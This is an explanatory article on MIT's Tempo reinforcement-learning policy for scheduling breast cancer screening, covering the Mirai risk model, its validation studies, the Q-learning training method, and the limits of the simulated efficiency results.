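# Tempo, MIT's reinforcement learning model for personalized breast cancer screening

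## Screening schedules and the Mirai risk score

Tempo is a machine-learning method that recommends when a woman should have her next mammogram to screen for breast cancer. Adam Yala, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed it with senior author Regina Barzilay and colleagues at MIT and at hospitals in the United States, Sweden and Taiwan. They published it in *Nature Medicine* on 13 January 2022. According to MIT News' *Seeing into the future*, Tempo uses an estimate of a woman's cancer risk to recommend a return visit in six months to three years, whereas standard practice offers only one or two years. An earlier model from the same group, Mirai, usually provides the risk estimate by analyzing the mammogram itself.

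### What the gap between mammograms changes

Screening is meant to find a cancer before it causes symptoms, when treatment works better. In *Screening för bröstcancer* (2023), Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare (Socialstyrelsen) credits the country's programme with cutting breast cancer deaths by 16 to 25 percent. Each additional mammogram is another chance to find a tumour early, but it can also do harm.

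Some of that harm comes from false positives, suspicious results in women who have no cancer. These lead to anxiety, further imaging and sometimes a biopsy. Screening also causes overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have troubled the woman in her lifetime. Doctors treat these cancers because nobody can tell at the time that they are harmless. Socialstyrelsen acknowledges that a small number of women lose part or all of a breast because of overdiagnosis. MIT News cites a meta-analysis of three randomized trials that put the overdiagnosis rate at 19 percent. The rate is hard to estimate, partly because of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk duct. The US Preventive Services Task Force states in *Breast Cancer* (2024) that it is unknown how much of the DCIS found by screening is overdiagnosis.

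Longer gaps between mammograms lead to more interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next scheduled one. Fiona Gilbert, a radiologist at the University of Cambridge, said in the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Tool Identifies Women at High Risk of Interval Breast Cancer* (2025) that these tend to be larger or more aggressive than cancers found at screening. *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems* (Rothwell, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites data from eight European programmes and from the British one in which interval cancers were twice as common in the second year after a clear mammogram as in the first.

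Annual screening is not necessarily best for everyone. The USPSTF cites US registry data in which the number of cancers at stage IIB or higher was the same with annual screening as with screening every two years, and modelling in which the two-year schedule gave more benefit for each false positive. These findings cover whole age groups, so they do not show whether some women within a group would do better with a shorter gap and others with a longer one.

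### Schedules go mostly by age

In the United States, the USPSTF recommends a mammogram every two years from age 40 to 74. It gives women with a family history of breast cancer or dense breasts the same interval as everyone else. It excludes only women at markedly higher risk, such as carriers of harmful BRCA1 or BRCA2 variants and women who have already had breast cancer. In Sweden, Socialstyrelsen requires the regions to offer free screening every 18 to 24 months, also from 40 to 74. According to Rothwell and colleagues, England's programme invites women every three years between 50 and 70, lets older women book for themselves, and screens high-risk women earlier and more often.

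Over twelve years of eligibility, a woman who attends every appointment has about six mammograms in the United States, six to eight in Sweden and four in England. England does not routinely invite women for screening at 45. A woman's schedule depends almost entirely on her country and age, and little on the characteristics of her breasts.

American screening guidelines vary. MIT News, writing in 2022, gave the guideline as a yearly mammogram from age 45 to 54, and Yala's lecture slides, *Seeing into the Future*, list conflicting one-size-fits-all guidelines among the faults of the present system. RSNA's *Changes in AI Mammogram Risk Scores Over Time* reports that the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network, in its 2026 guidelines, advises women from age 35 to consider MRI in addition to a yearly mammogram if an AI model reading their images puts their five-year risk above 1.7 percent. This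 adds a second kind of scan for some women but does not change the yearly interval.

### How Mirai turns a mammogram into a risk

Clinicians have long estimated breast cancer risk from facts about the patient. The Tyrer-Cuzick model, the usual benchmark in this literature, uses age, family history, hormonal factors and breast density, among other things. Mirai starts from the mammogram. According to MIT's account of the design in *Robust artificial intelligence tools to predict future cancer* (Gordon, 2021), the team trained the model on more than 200,000 examinations from Massachusetts General Hospital (MGH) in Boston.

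A standard examination consists of four images, two views of each breast. A neural network called the image encoder converts each image into a vector, a list of numbers that summarizes the picture, and a second network merges the four vectors into one for the whole examination. According to a caption from the Mirai paper, reprinted by Imaging Technology News, the encoder is ResNet-18, a fairly small image-recognition network, and the merging network is a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Mirai needs all four views. When Rothwell and colleagues assembled 136,901 English mammograms to test Mirai and three competing models, they had to drop 17,082 because the views were not standard.

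A network can also learn quirks of the mammography machine instead of features of the breast. Gordon reports that ordinary training gave inconsistent predictions within a single hospital before and after it changed its machines. Yala's team responded with adversarial training. They added a second network, the discriminator, to identify the machine from the examination's vector, and trained Mirai both to predict cancer accurately and to make the discriminator fail. If the discriminator can do no better than guess, the vector contains little usable information about the machine.

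Mirai can also use the traditional risk factors but does not require them. One module learns to predict every factor that Tyrer-Cuzick uses from the image. Mirai uses the true values when a hospital has them and its own predictions otherwise. Many hospitals, including Karolinska in Sweden and Chang Gung in Taiwan, had no system for supplying this data.

The last step produces the risks. Yala writes it as a sum, which in slightly plainer notation is

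P(cancer within *k* years) = B + H₁ + H₂ + … + H*ₖ*, for *k* from 1 to 5.

B is a baseline risk, and each H is the risk that one further year adds. The model computes all of them from the same examination. In an invented example, a baseline of 0.4 percent and yearly additions of 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5 percentage points give a one-year risk of 0.7 percent and a five-year risk of 2.3 percent. No addition can be negative, so the five-year risk cannot be lower than the two-year risk, as it could be if the team had trained a separate model for each horizon. The sum also lets the model learn from incomplete records. If the hospital followed a woman for only three years, her record still provides evidence about those years.

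This version of Mirai uses only the current examination, although Gordon mentions that the team hoped to add comparison with earlier ones.

### How well Mirai ranks women

The usual measure of such a model is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen woman who developed cancer within five years than to a randomly chosen woman who did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The C-index is a similar measure that also accounts for how soon each cancer appeared.

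Yala reports a five-year AUC of 0.76 for Mirai and 0.62 for Tyrer-Cuzick on MGH patients held out from training. Yala, Mikhael and colleagues introduced Mirai in the 2021 paper *Toward robust mammography-based models for breast cancer risk*. They report that, of the women who developed cancer within five years, Mirai had placed 41.5 percent in its high-risk group and Tyrer-Cuzick had placed 22.9 percent. This is a large improvement, but Mirai still did not flag more than half of these women.

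In a later validation at seven hospitals, Mirai had five-year AUCs from 0.75 to 0.82. The ASCO Post's *AI-Based Breast Cancer Risk Model* gives the figures for each hospital.

| Hospital | Mammograms | Followed by cancer within five years | C-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGH, United States | 25,855 | 588 | 0.75 |
| Novant, United States | 14,157 | 235 | 0.75 |
| Emory, United States | 44,008 | 1,003 | 0.77 |
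| Maccabi-Assuta, Israel | 6,189 | 186 | 0.77 |
| Karolinska, Sweden | 19,328 | 1,413 | 0.81 |
| Chang Gung, Taiwan | 13,356 | 244 | 0.79 |
| Barretos, Brazil | 5,900 | 146 | 0.84 |

Cancer followed 7 percent of the mammograms in the Karolinska set, compared with 2 or 3 percent at most of the other hospitals, so the set does not resemble an ordinary screening population. At Emory, the high-risk group included 33.9 percent of future cancers among Black patients and 40.0 percent among White patients, rates the investigators call similar.

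Mirai's developers and their partners produced these results from 2021 and 2022, and other groups have mostly found lower numbers. Arasu and colleagues, cited in *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Imaging Biomarker Based on Mammography for Breast Cancer Risk Prediction*, measured a five-year AUC of 0.67 for Mirai and 0.61 for the clinical model of the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium (BCSC), a network of US imaging registries. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* (2024) found a C-index of 0.63 in Mexico. The C-index was 0.55 on IMS machines and 0.63 on machines from Hologic, the make on which Mirai was trained, but there were so few cancers that the two estimates overlap widely. Mirai's lead over the clinical models nearly disappears over ten years, twice the span it was built for. DenseBreast-info's *New Paper* reports ten-year AUCs in a Swedish cohort of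 0.66 for Mirai, 0.66 for BCSC, 0.64 for Tyrer-Cuzick and 0.72 for a newer AI model.

In *Are better AI algorithms for breast cancer detection also better at predicting*, Santeramo, Damiani and colleagues (2024) studied 1,693 women whose cancers were found through England's screening programme, each paired with a woman of the same age without cancer. They ran Mirai on the mammogram that led to the diagnosis and on one from three years earlier, which radiologists had read as clear. The AUC was 0.89 on the later mammogram and 0.67 on the earlier one. On the earlier mammograms, Mirai was better at predicting cancers that turned out to be large than those that turned out to be small. Santeramo and colleagues conclude that Mirai works as a risk model because it detects early signs of cancer, although they allow that it might be responding to some general change in the breast. If they are right,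 a high score is partly a reason to screen again soon, and it becomes less informative over time.

### Interval cancers and calibration

*Evaluation of a Mammography-based Deep Learning Model for Breast Cancer Risk Prediction* (Rothwell, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of Mirai on interval cancers. It used 134,217 mammograms taken between 2014 and 2016 in England's screening programme, which invites women every three years. All the mammograms were read as clear at the time, but 524 of the women later developed an interval cancer. Mirai's AUC was 0.72 for cancers within one year, 0.67 within two years and 0.67 within three. Rothwell and colleagues found no evidence of a real difference between the three AUCs, although RSNA announced that Mirai did better in the first year.

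The fifth of women with the highest three-year scores accounted for 222 of the 524 interval cancers, or 42.4 percent, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance. About 8 in every 1,000 women in that group had an interval cancer, against about 3 in every 1,000 of the rest. The score is useful for identifying women at higher risk, but more than 99 percent of the women in the top fifth did not have an interval cancer before their next appointment.

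In 2026, Rothwell and colleagues compared Mirai with competing algorithms from iCAD, ScreenPoint Medical and Google, but masked the algorithms' names by agreement with the companies. The top fifth of scores contained between 41.9 and 59.3 percent of interval cancers, depending on the algorithm. Mirai's 42.4 percent from the year before would be near the bottom of that range, if the two cohorts, which are similar but not identical, can be compared.

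All of these figures measure how well a model ranks women by risk. They do not measure calibration, which is how closely the predicted risks match the number of cancers that occur. A model could double every woman's predicted risk and keep the same AUC. *Performance of clinical breast cancer risk prediction models* (Kaul et al., 2026) examined calibration in 12,308 women from the Mayo Clinic Biobank, 250 of whom developed breast cancer within five years. Mirai ranked the women about as well as the best clinical model or better, with a C-index of 0.71 against 0.59 to 0.68. Its calibration looked good overall, with a ratio of observed to expected cancers of 0.96, where 1 is ideal. The Gail model, an older questionnaire-based tool, had a ratio of 1.22 and BCSC had 1.38, so both predicted too few cancers. Tyrer-Cuzick, with a density measurement and a genetic score added, had a ratio of 0.99.

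Mirai was well calibrated on average, but it overestimated risk for women at the low end, roughly half the cohort. It also overestimated invasive cancer, with a ratio of 0.68, compared with 0.86 to 0.99 for the clinical models. This second overestimate may come from the comparison rather than the model. Only 176 of the 250 cancers were invasive, and both of Mirai's ratios imply about 260 expected cancers, as they would if a single score for any breast cancer, including DCIS, had been compared with each total. The overestimate at the low end is a bigger problem for adjusting screening intervals, because these women might safely wait longer, and a rule with a fixed cut-off would call some of them back too soon.

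### From a risk to a date

A five-year risk of 2 percent from Mirai does not determine when a woman should have her next mammogram. Someone still has to decide how many extra mammograms an earlier diagnosis is worth, which depends on what women want and what a health service can supply. In the RSNA release, Gilbert calculated that offering additional scans to women with the top fifth of scores in Britain would require capacity for 440,000 women a year.

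Two women can have the same five-year risk, one with most of it in the first year and the other with most of it in the fifth, so it would make little sense to screen them on the same date. Their scores will also change, but Mirai can only update them from a new mammogram, and the screening schedule has to set the date of that mammogram.

Yala describes two existing ways to set screening schedules. In the first, expert panels write guidelines, and most of these panels meet about every five years. In the second, modellers simulate patients under different schedules. This requires a full probabilistic model of the disease and, in Yala's view, leaves no way to add a new risk model or check the result on real patients. He and his colleagues built Tempo to learn the schedule from real patients' records, with the risk score as its input.

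## How Tempo chooses the next screening date

Tempo consists of two neural networks, which Yala and his colleagues trained one after the other. The risk progression model estimates what a woman's risk score would have been on dates when she had no mammogram. The screening policy takes a risk score and recommends when she should return for screening.

### Filling in missing risk scores

To train a policy on old records, the developers had to simulate schedules that the women never followed. Suppose a woman had mammograms a year apart, but a candidate policy would have screened her again after six months. The simulation then needs her risk score at six months, but there is no mammogram from that date for Mirai to analyze.

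The risk progression model estimates the missing score from earlier ones. Yala's slides describe its task as learning P(rₜ | rₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₂, …, r₀), the probability of each possible score at time *t* given all earlier scores. According to Yala's *Tempo*, the method's public code repository, the model is a recurrent network. Such a network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries forward a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarizes the sequence so far. This one has two layers and a hidden state of 100 numbers. At each step it predicts the next score from the previous score and the hidden state. If the woman had no mammogram at the previous step, the network uses its own prediction in place of that step's score.

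In one example from the slides, a woman has a Mirai score of 0.80 at the start and 0.90 a year later, and the model estimates her score at six months as 0.85. The model uses only earlier scores, so 0.85 is not an average of the two, even though it is halfway between them. At one year, the model uses the actual score of 0.90. Longer gaps are harder to fill because the model must make more estimates in a row. If a woman has three years between mammograms, it must make five, and an error in the first carries over into the rest.

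The team tried networks of different sizes on a separate set of MGH patients and kept the one with the lowest KL divergence, a measure of how far predicted probabilities are from the real ones.

Fitting medical histories to a regular grid of dates can lead to worse treatment policies. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies that trained treatment policies on health records. In 43 of them, including Tempo with its six-month steps, the researchers had converted the records to regular intervals. In the paper's simulation of diabetes patients, insulin policies trained on data averaged into four-hour blocks did worse than the simulated clinician whose decisions they had learned from, yet a standard test on the same data predicted a large improvement. Tempo fills gaps instead of averaging events, and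 in the simulation gap-filling did less damage and left the test reasonably accurate. Insulin dosing is also very different from mammography, so the result is a reason for caution about Tempo but not evidence that it fails.

### How Mirai scores change over time

The slides compare the risk progression model with the simplest alternative, assuming that a woman's score stays the same. That assumption is nearly right for most women. In June 2026, RSNA announced a study of 158,807 mammograms from 54,014 women. Constance Lehman, an MGH radiologist who co-wrote the Tempo paper and now also heads the company Clairity, led the study. AuntMinnie's *AI risk scores increase over time in women who develop breast cancer* confirms that the study used Mirai. Scores rose by 1.13 points a year in the 817 women who developed cancer and by 0.09 points a year in the rest.

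Lehman presented an earlier version, with 159,556 mammograms, at a conference in December 2025. AuntMinnie's *Mirai shows changes over time for breast cancer prediction* (2025) gives that version's median scores, which appear to be five-year risks in percent.

| Time before the final mammogram | Women without cancer | Women who developed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 6 years | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 4 to 5 years | 2.0 | 2.3 |
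| 3 to 4 years | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 2 to 3 years | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 1 to 2 years | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Final mammogram | 2.2 | 6.6 |

Most of the rise in the score comes at the final mammogram, which usually led to the diagnosis, since screening found 83 percent of these cancers. RSNA shows the images of a 75-year-old woman whose score was 2.0 in 2015, 3.6 in 2021 and 15.3 in 2022, when a new mass appeared. The early rows of the table are less certain than the study's size suggests, because the women with cancer contributed only 2,227 mammograms, on average fewer than three each.

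A model that predicts risk from past scores can extend a gradual trend, but it has little basis for predicting a jump from 3.6 to 15.3. So when a simulated schedule adds a mammogram shortly before a diagnosis, the estimated score may be lower than the score from a real image. The policy could then react more slowly in the simulation than it would with a patient. Yala's slides list robustness to risk progression among the areas that still need work.

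### Six intervals and a reward

The screening policy is a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network with no memory of earlier inputs. It takes the woman's current risk assessment and the preference weights, and assigns a value to each of six return intervals: 6, 12, 18, 24, 30 or 36 months. When she comes back, Mirai produces a new score and the policy recommends another interval. Two women with the same current assessment and preference weights get the same recommendation, even if one woman's risk has doubled since her last visit and the other's has not changed.

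Training adjusts the policy to maximize the reward, which the slides write as

reward = λ₁ × early detection benefit − λ₂ × screening cost.

The preference weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each part counts. Screening cost is the average number of mammograms the policy recommends per year, which is two for a woman who returns every six months and one-third for a woman who returns every three years.

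Early detection benefit is the number of months between a recommended mammogram and the woman's actual diagnosis. Two conditions limit it. The recommended date must come after her last clear mammogram, since radiologists found nothing then. According to MIT News, Tempo also assumes that a cancer can be caught at most 18 months early, which seems to mean that a simulated mammogram any earlier finds nothing.

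MIT News describes a woman with a clear mammogram at year two and a diagnosis at year four. If Tempo had scheduled her next mammogram at two and a half years, the benefit would be 18 months, the most the assumption allows. At three years, it would be 12 months. Some of the fixed schedules in the slides' comparison have negative results, which is only possible if late detection counts against them, so a mammogram after year four would count as a delay.

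The slides also work through two patients. The first is the woman with scores of 0.80 and 0.90. She had mammograms at 0, 12 and 24 months, and doctors found her cancer at 24 months. Tempo recommends a screen every six months, so in the simulation she has screens at 0, 6, 12 and 18 months. The 18-month screen comes after her last clear mammogram and six months before her diagnosis, so her result is four screens and a benefit of six months.

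The second woman has scores of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.12 at yearly mammograms. Tempo schedules her next mammogram for three years later. She has two screens instead of three, and the benefit is zero, presumably because she had no cancer to find. The scores in both examples are much higher than typical real scores in Lehman's study and are only meant to show that one woman is high-risk and the other is low-risk.

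Whether the first woman's extra screen was worthwhile depends on the weights. The slides use 0.9 for early detection and 0.1 for cost as an example. If cost is the number of screens, as in the slides' calculations for these patients, Tempo's schedule scores 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 4 = 5.0, while her actual schedule scores −0.3. With the weights reversed, Tempo's schedule scores −3.0 and the actual one −2.7, so the extra screen is no longer worthwhile. For the second woman, the three-year interval scores higher whenever cost has any weight.

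These sums use the outcome, which is still unknown when the woman leaves the clinic. A few women with low scores will develop cancer, but the policy has to give them the same interval as everyone else with that score. It therefore learns the interval that earns the most reward on average.

### Q-learning

An interval also affects later decisions. Scheduling a woman's next screening in three years saves mammograms but gives up the chance to detect a rise in her score after one year. A policy based only on the immediate reward would not account for this. Tempo's training uses a form of Q-learning, which *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) credits to Watkins and Dayan (1992).

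Q-learning estimates a number Q(*s*, *a*) for every state *s* and action *a*. In Tempo, the state is the woman's risk assessment and the action is the interval until the next screening. Q(*s*, *a*) is the total expected reward from choosing *a* now and the best available actions from then on. Once the estimates are good, the policy is to choose the action with the highest Q.

The estimates start out random and improve through simulated visits. Each visit supplies a state, an action, a reward *r* and the next state *s′*. Training moves Q(s, a) toward the target

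r + γ × max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions *a′* available at the next visit, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Take an invented case in which Q for a 12-month return is 2.0. The simulated visit gives a reward of −0.1, the best Q at the next visit is 3.0, and γ is 0.9. The target is −0.1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 2.6, so training raises the estimate from 2.0 toward 2.6.

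The last visit in a woman's record has no next visit, so its target is just the reward. A reward for early detection first raises the value of the choice that led directly to it. That value is then used in the target for the previous visit, so later rounds of training credit earlier choices too.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this resembles ordinary supervised training, except that the network's own estimates help produce the targets. The targets therefore change with every update, which can make training unstable. Yala's slides give two standard remedies. A second copy of the network computes the targets and stays fixed for about 100 steps at a time. The team also stored simulated visits in a replay buffer and drew them at random, so the network would not train on a run of similar cases. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that stored visits remain usable because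 Q-learning can learn from actions that an older version of the policy chose.

During training, the policy also chooses some intervals at random to learn what rewards they produce. This would be dangerous with real patients, as Frost and colleagues note of reinforcement learning in medicine generally, but the women in Tempo's training data had already received their care. The simulation relies on the simplifying assumption that a mammogram affects only when doctors find a cancer, so it can reuse the same diagnosis date for every schedule. A drug dose, by contrast, changes the patient's condition, so records from one dose are little help in predicting the effects of another.

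The slides contrast Tempo's approach with imitation, in which a network learns to reproduce a target screening interval for each woman and loses reward in proportion to its distance from that target. Imitation is simpler, but someone has to decide the right interval in advance.

### One policy for many preferences

Ordinary Q-learning combines the benefit and burden of screening into a single reward, so their relative weights must be fixed before training. A hospital that wanted fewer mammograms would have to train a new policy. Tempo avoids this with envelope Q-learning, which *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) introduced for problems with several competing goals.

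Envelope Q-learning keeps the goals separate by making each Q a vector of two numbers, one for future early detection and one for future screening cost. With six intervals, the network outputs twelve numbers. To choose an interval, the policy multiplies each number by its goal's weight, adds the two results for each interval, and takes the interval with the highest sum. In the invented example below, benefit is measured in months and cost in mammograms.

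| Return in | Benefit | Cost | Sum with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Sum with weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.0 | 6 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| 12 months | 3.0 | 3 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| 36 months | 0.5 | 1 | 0.35 | −0.25 |

Given the same vectors, a clinic that gives most weight to early detection would call this woman back in six months, while one that uses equal weights would call her back in twelve.

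The real method has a complication. The future benefit of a six-month return depends on the intervals that follow it, and those depend on the weights too. The network therefore takes the weights λ as an input, and its values are Q(s, a, λ). The training target becomes

y = r + γQ(s′, a\*, λ′\*),

where *r* is now a vector and a\* and λ′\* are the action and the weights that together maximize λ · Q(s′, a, λ′). The dot stands for the weighted sum.

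Envelope Q-learning is unusual in that it searches over λ′. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the network is being trained for weights of 0.9 and 0.1. At the next visit, its best vector for those weights is 3 months of benefit and 5 mammograms, which gives a weighted sum of 2.2. Training for equal weights has already produced a vector of 4 months and 3 mammograms, which gives 3.3 under the weights 0.9 and 0.1. Envelope Q-learning uses this better vector in the target. An older method, scalarized Q-learning, uses only the values for the current weights, so it would have to learn the better course again. If the immediate reward is no benefit and one mammogram, and γ is 0.9, the new target is 3.6 months of benefit and 3.7 mammograms.

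The preference weights influence which screening interval the policy chooses, but once an interval is chosen, they do not affect what happens to the woman. Training can therefore pair each stored simulated visit with many randomly drawn weights. The network learns from every pair, which allows it to cover the whole range of preferences. After training, a clinician can enter different weights and get a different schedule from the same policy.

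Yang and colleagues prove that exact updates of this kind converge. With γ at 0.9, each round removes at least a tenth of the remaining error in the weighted sums. A neural network only approximates the updates, so errors can build up. If each round is off by at most some amount, the final error can be up to ten times that amount.

They also compared the envelope method with scalarized Q-learning on four tasks. In a simple treasure-hunting game with two goals, both methods found nearly all the best solutions, with the envelope method scoring 0.994 out of 1 and scalarized Q-learning 0.989. The envelope method had a clearer advantage in a restaurant-booking dialogue, also with two goals, where its average utility was 2.65 against 2.38. In a version of *Super Mario Bros.* with five goals, it scored about twice as high, although results varied widely between runs. Tempo has two goals and six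 actions, so these results suggest a negligible to moderate gain over scalarized Q-learning.

A weighted sum cannot express every preference directly. For example, a health service may want the earliest possible detection with no more than one mammogram per woman per year, but it cannot set that limit through the weights alone. In practice, it would try different weights until the average number of mammograms is within the limit. Yala's slides recommend that a hospital test the policy on its own past data before picking an operating point. They list how to find out what patients prefer as an open problem.

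### Is reinforcement learning necessary?

Yeoh, Strand and colleagues (2024) argue in *A new Time-decay Radiomics Integrated Network (TRINet)* that reinforcement learning with neural networks may be unnecessary when screening takes place at fixed intervals. They add that it is hard to train because it needs a lot of data and can be unstable. Fredrik Strand, of Karolinska, is also an author of the Tempo paper.

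TRINet forecasts risk at six-month steps up to five years and leaves the choice of date to the radiologist. Like Mirai, it adds yearly increments to a baseline risk, but it also uses a time-interval embedding, a learned list of numbers for each of eleven time points from zero to five years. It also uses a woman's earlier mammograms, giving more weight to recent ones, so unlike Tempo's policy it can respond directly to changes in the breast. The radiologist would choose a cut-off for each forecast date that balances missed cancers against false alarms. A woman whose risk was above the six-month cut-off would come back soon, and one whose risk stayed below the cut-offs for later dates could wait.

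On American data from Emory, TRINet's AUC was 0.851 for predicting cancer within one year and 0.789 within five. These figures do not measure how many mammograms its cut-offs would require or how much earlier they would find cancers. The description of the embedding is also ambiguous, because Yeoh and colleagues define the interval in one place as the time between two screenings and in another as the time until cancer occurs, which a clinic could not know.

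The cut-offs are easier to explain to a patient than a trained policy, and a radiologist can adjust one without changing the model. But choosing them still means trading early detection against extra mammograms. Tempo's weights make that trade-off explicit, whereas a radiologist using cut-offs would have to set it separately for every horizon. The cut-offs also ignore appointments after the next one, which Q-learning takes into account. How much this helps depends on whether a simpler rule using the same Mirai scores would find cancers as early with as few mammograms.

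## What the tests on past patients showed

Yala and his colleagues trained all their policies on MGH records and tested them on held-back records of women from MGH, Emory in the United States, Karolinska in Sweden and Chang Gung in Taiwan. According to the method's code repository, the team simulated each policy's recommendations for these women, as it had in training.

The outside hospitals are a harder test because Mirai and Tempo were both trained on MGH data and could have learned patterns specific to MGH. According to the repository, Tempo-Mirai was significantly more efficient than current clinical schedules at all four hospitals.

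### Efficiency at MGH

Yala's slides define the measure as

efficiency = early detection benefit ÷ average mammograms per year.

The benefit is an average in months, so a schedule that gains three months with 1.5 mammograms a year has an efficiency of 2. The slides give these results for MGH:

| Schedule | Risk score | Source of the intervals | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempo-Mirai | Mirai | Reinforcement learning | 4.3 |
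| Tempo on Tyrer-Cuzick scores | Tyrer-Cuzick | Reinforcement learning | 2.1 |
| Supervised policy | Mirai | Imitation of target intervals | 1.6 |
| Annual screening | None | Fixed rule | 0.8 |

Screening every two years and screening by age both had negative efficiencies, one of −4.4 and the other of −10.3.

Tempo-Mirai used about as many mammograms at MGH as annual screening, so its lead over the annual schedule comes mostly from how it distributed them among women. Replacing Mirai's scores with Tyrer-Cuzick's weaker ones, while keeping Tempo's training, cut the efficiency by half. Keeping Mirai's scores but replacing reinforcement learning with imitation learning cut it by more than half, so at MGH the training method mattered at least as much as the risk model.

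This partly answers whether a simpler rule would do as well, but Tempo had an advantage because its reward uses the same two quantities as the efficiency measure. Imitation, by contrast, would do worse if its target intervals were badly chosen. A comparison with a few Mirai cut-offs tuned to the same measure would be more informative, but the slides don't report one.

Negative efficiencies are hard to interpret because the delay is divided by the number of mammograms per year. Suppose two schedules each delay diagnosis by three months, one with a mammogram every year and the other with one every two years. Their efficiencies are −3 and −6, so the schedule that gets the same result with half the mammograms looks twice as bad. A negative value does mean later detection than the women actually had, but its size is not a good guide to how much worse a schedule is.

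### Four and a half months, and 25 percent fewer mammograms

MIT News reports that at MGH, Tempo-Mirai recommended roughly one mammogram a year and found cancers about four and a half months earlier in the simulation. It also reports that at Karolinska, Tempo-Mirai detected cancers earlier than annual screening while using 25 percent fewer mammograms.

The baseline for the MGH figure appears to be the care the women actually received. A gain of four and a half months at about one mammogram a year is consistent with Tempo's efficiency of 4.3. Annual screening, with an efficiency of 0.8, also gained a little under a month over the same baseline, perhaps because simulated women never miss an appointment. Tempo's lead over a strictly kept annual schedule would then be closer to three and a half months. The average must also cover only the women who developed cancer. They were a small minority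 at MGH, and a maximum gain of 18 months each could not have raised the average for all women to four and a half months.

The saving at Karolinska is measured against annual screening, but Swedish regions invite women every 18 to 24 months, or 0.5 to 0.67 times a year. A quarter fewer mammograms than annual screening is 0.75 a year, or one every 16 months. That is 12 to 50 percent more than the Swedish programme now offers. The Karolinska records used to validate Mirai also contained far more cancers than an ordinary screening population would. If Tempo was tested on similar records, it would probably recommend fewer mammograms for Swedish women in general, because fewer of them would have high risk scores.

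### Whether an earlier mammogram would have found the cancer

No woman in these tests followed Tempo's schedule. The benefit comes from mammograms that were never taken. They count under Tempo's 18-month assumption, although nobody knows whether they would have shown a tumour.

Real mammograms taken that close to a diagnosis often show no sign of the cancer. *Tumour growth rate and invasive interval cancer characteristics* (Nanaa, Manavaki and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the last clear mammograms of 476 British women who later had an interval cancer. In 195 cases, or 41 percent, radiologists could not see the cancer even in hindsight. Of the 79 cancers diagnosed within a year of the mammogram, 25 were invisible. Only 24 of the 476 mammograms had obvious signs that the original readers had missed.

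Interval cancers are by definition the ones that screening failed to catch, so these figures exaggerate the problem for cancers in general. But a Norwegian trial described in *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* included a similar review of 91 cancers that screening caught one round later, and half of the earlier examinations showed no sign of them. Norwegian rounds are two years apart, longer than Tempo's 18-month limit, so this is weaker evidence against Tempo.

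Tumours also grow at very different speeds. Among the cancers that Nanaa and colleagues could measure on both mammograms, the median time for a tumour to double in volume was 272 days for the common hormone-sensitive types and 119 days for triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type. At those rates, a tumour 20 mm across at diagnosis would, 18 months earlier, have measured about 13 mm if it was hormone-sensitive and about 7 mm if it was triple-negative. Nanaa and colleagues take the smallest visible size to be 10 mm in dense tissue and 5 mm in fatty tissue. So in a dense breast, the 18-month assumption would hold for the hormone-sensitive tumour but not for the triple-negative one.

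Studies of lead time show the same variation. Lead time is the period between a cancer's detection at screening and the date when symptoms would have revealed it. *Evaluation of the Slovenian Breast Cancer Screening Programme* uses a tumour growth model to estimate it for individual women. The median was 1.23 years, but for a quarter of the women it was under six months and for another quarter over two and a half years. Lead time differs slightly from the quantity Tempo needs, because many of the women in its records were diagnosed at screening and not from symptoms. Still, these estimates suggest that 18 months is a sensible average but a poor estimate for most individuals.

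Tempo's policies were trained on the assumption that a cancer is detectable 18 months before diagnosis. Yala's team acknowledged that the right figure depends on the tumour and proposed using growth models to address this. They also repeated the test assuming that a cancer is detectable only 6 or 12 months before diagnosis, and the same policies still beat current guidelines without retraining.

So Tempo's advantage does not depend on the number 18. But the ranking of schedules could change if detectability varies with the Mirai score. For example, slow-growing cancers might leave faint signs that raise the score for years, while fast-growing ones appear in women whose scores were low. Tempo would then give extra mammograms to women with slow-growing cancers and leave longer gaps for the women who needed earlier detection. The test would not reveal this under any of its three assumptions,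 because each applied the same limit to every cancer.

The evidence on that possibility is mixed. Pesapane, Nicosia and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* that image-based risk models are most reliable for hormone-sensitive cancers and less certain for triple-negative ones. They want programmes to limit how far they lengthen screening intervals until prospective safety data are available. But Brentnall, Atakpa and colleagues (2023), in *An optimization framework to guide the choice of thresholds*, cite an English study in which Mirai predicted interval cancers about as well as cancers found at screening. A model that systematically missed fast-growing cancers should have done worse on interval cancers.

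### Harms that the cost does not count

MIT News concedes that Tempo's screening cost, a count of mammograms, does not explicitly include false positives or other harms.

Figures in *Cost-Effectiveness of AI for Risk-Stratified Breast Cancer Screening* (Hill, Roadevin and colleagues, 2024) show how much is missing. The paper measures harm in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. Discomfort causes a loss of 0.0014 QALYs per mammogram, and each false positive causes a loss of 0.0771, 55 times as much. The chance of a false positive is 1.5 percent per mammogram in the least dense breasts and 2.9 percent in the densest, so the average loss from false positives is between 0.0012 and 0.0022 QALYs per mammogram, about the same as the loss from discomfort.

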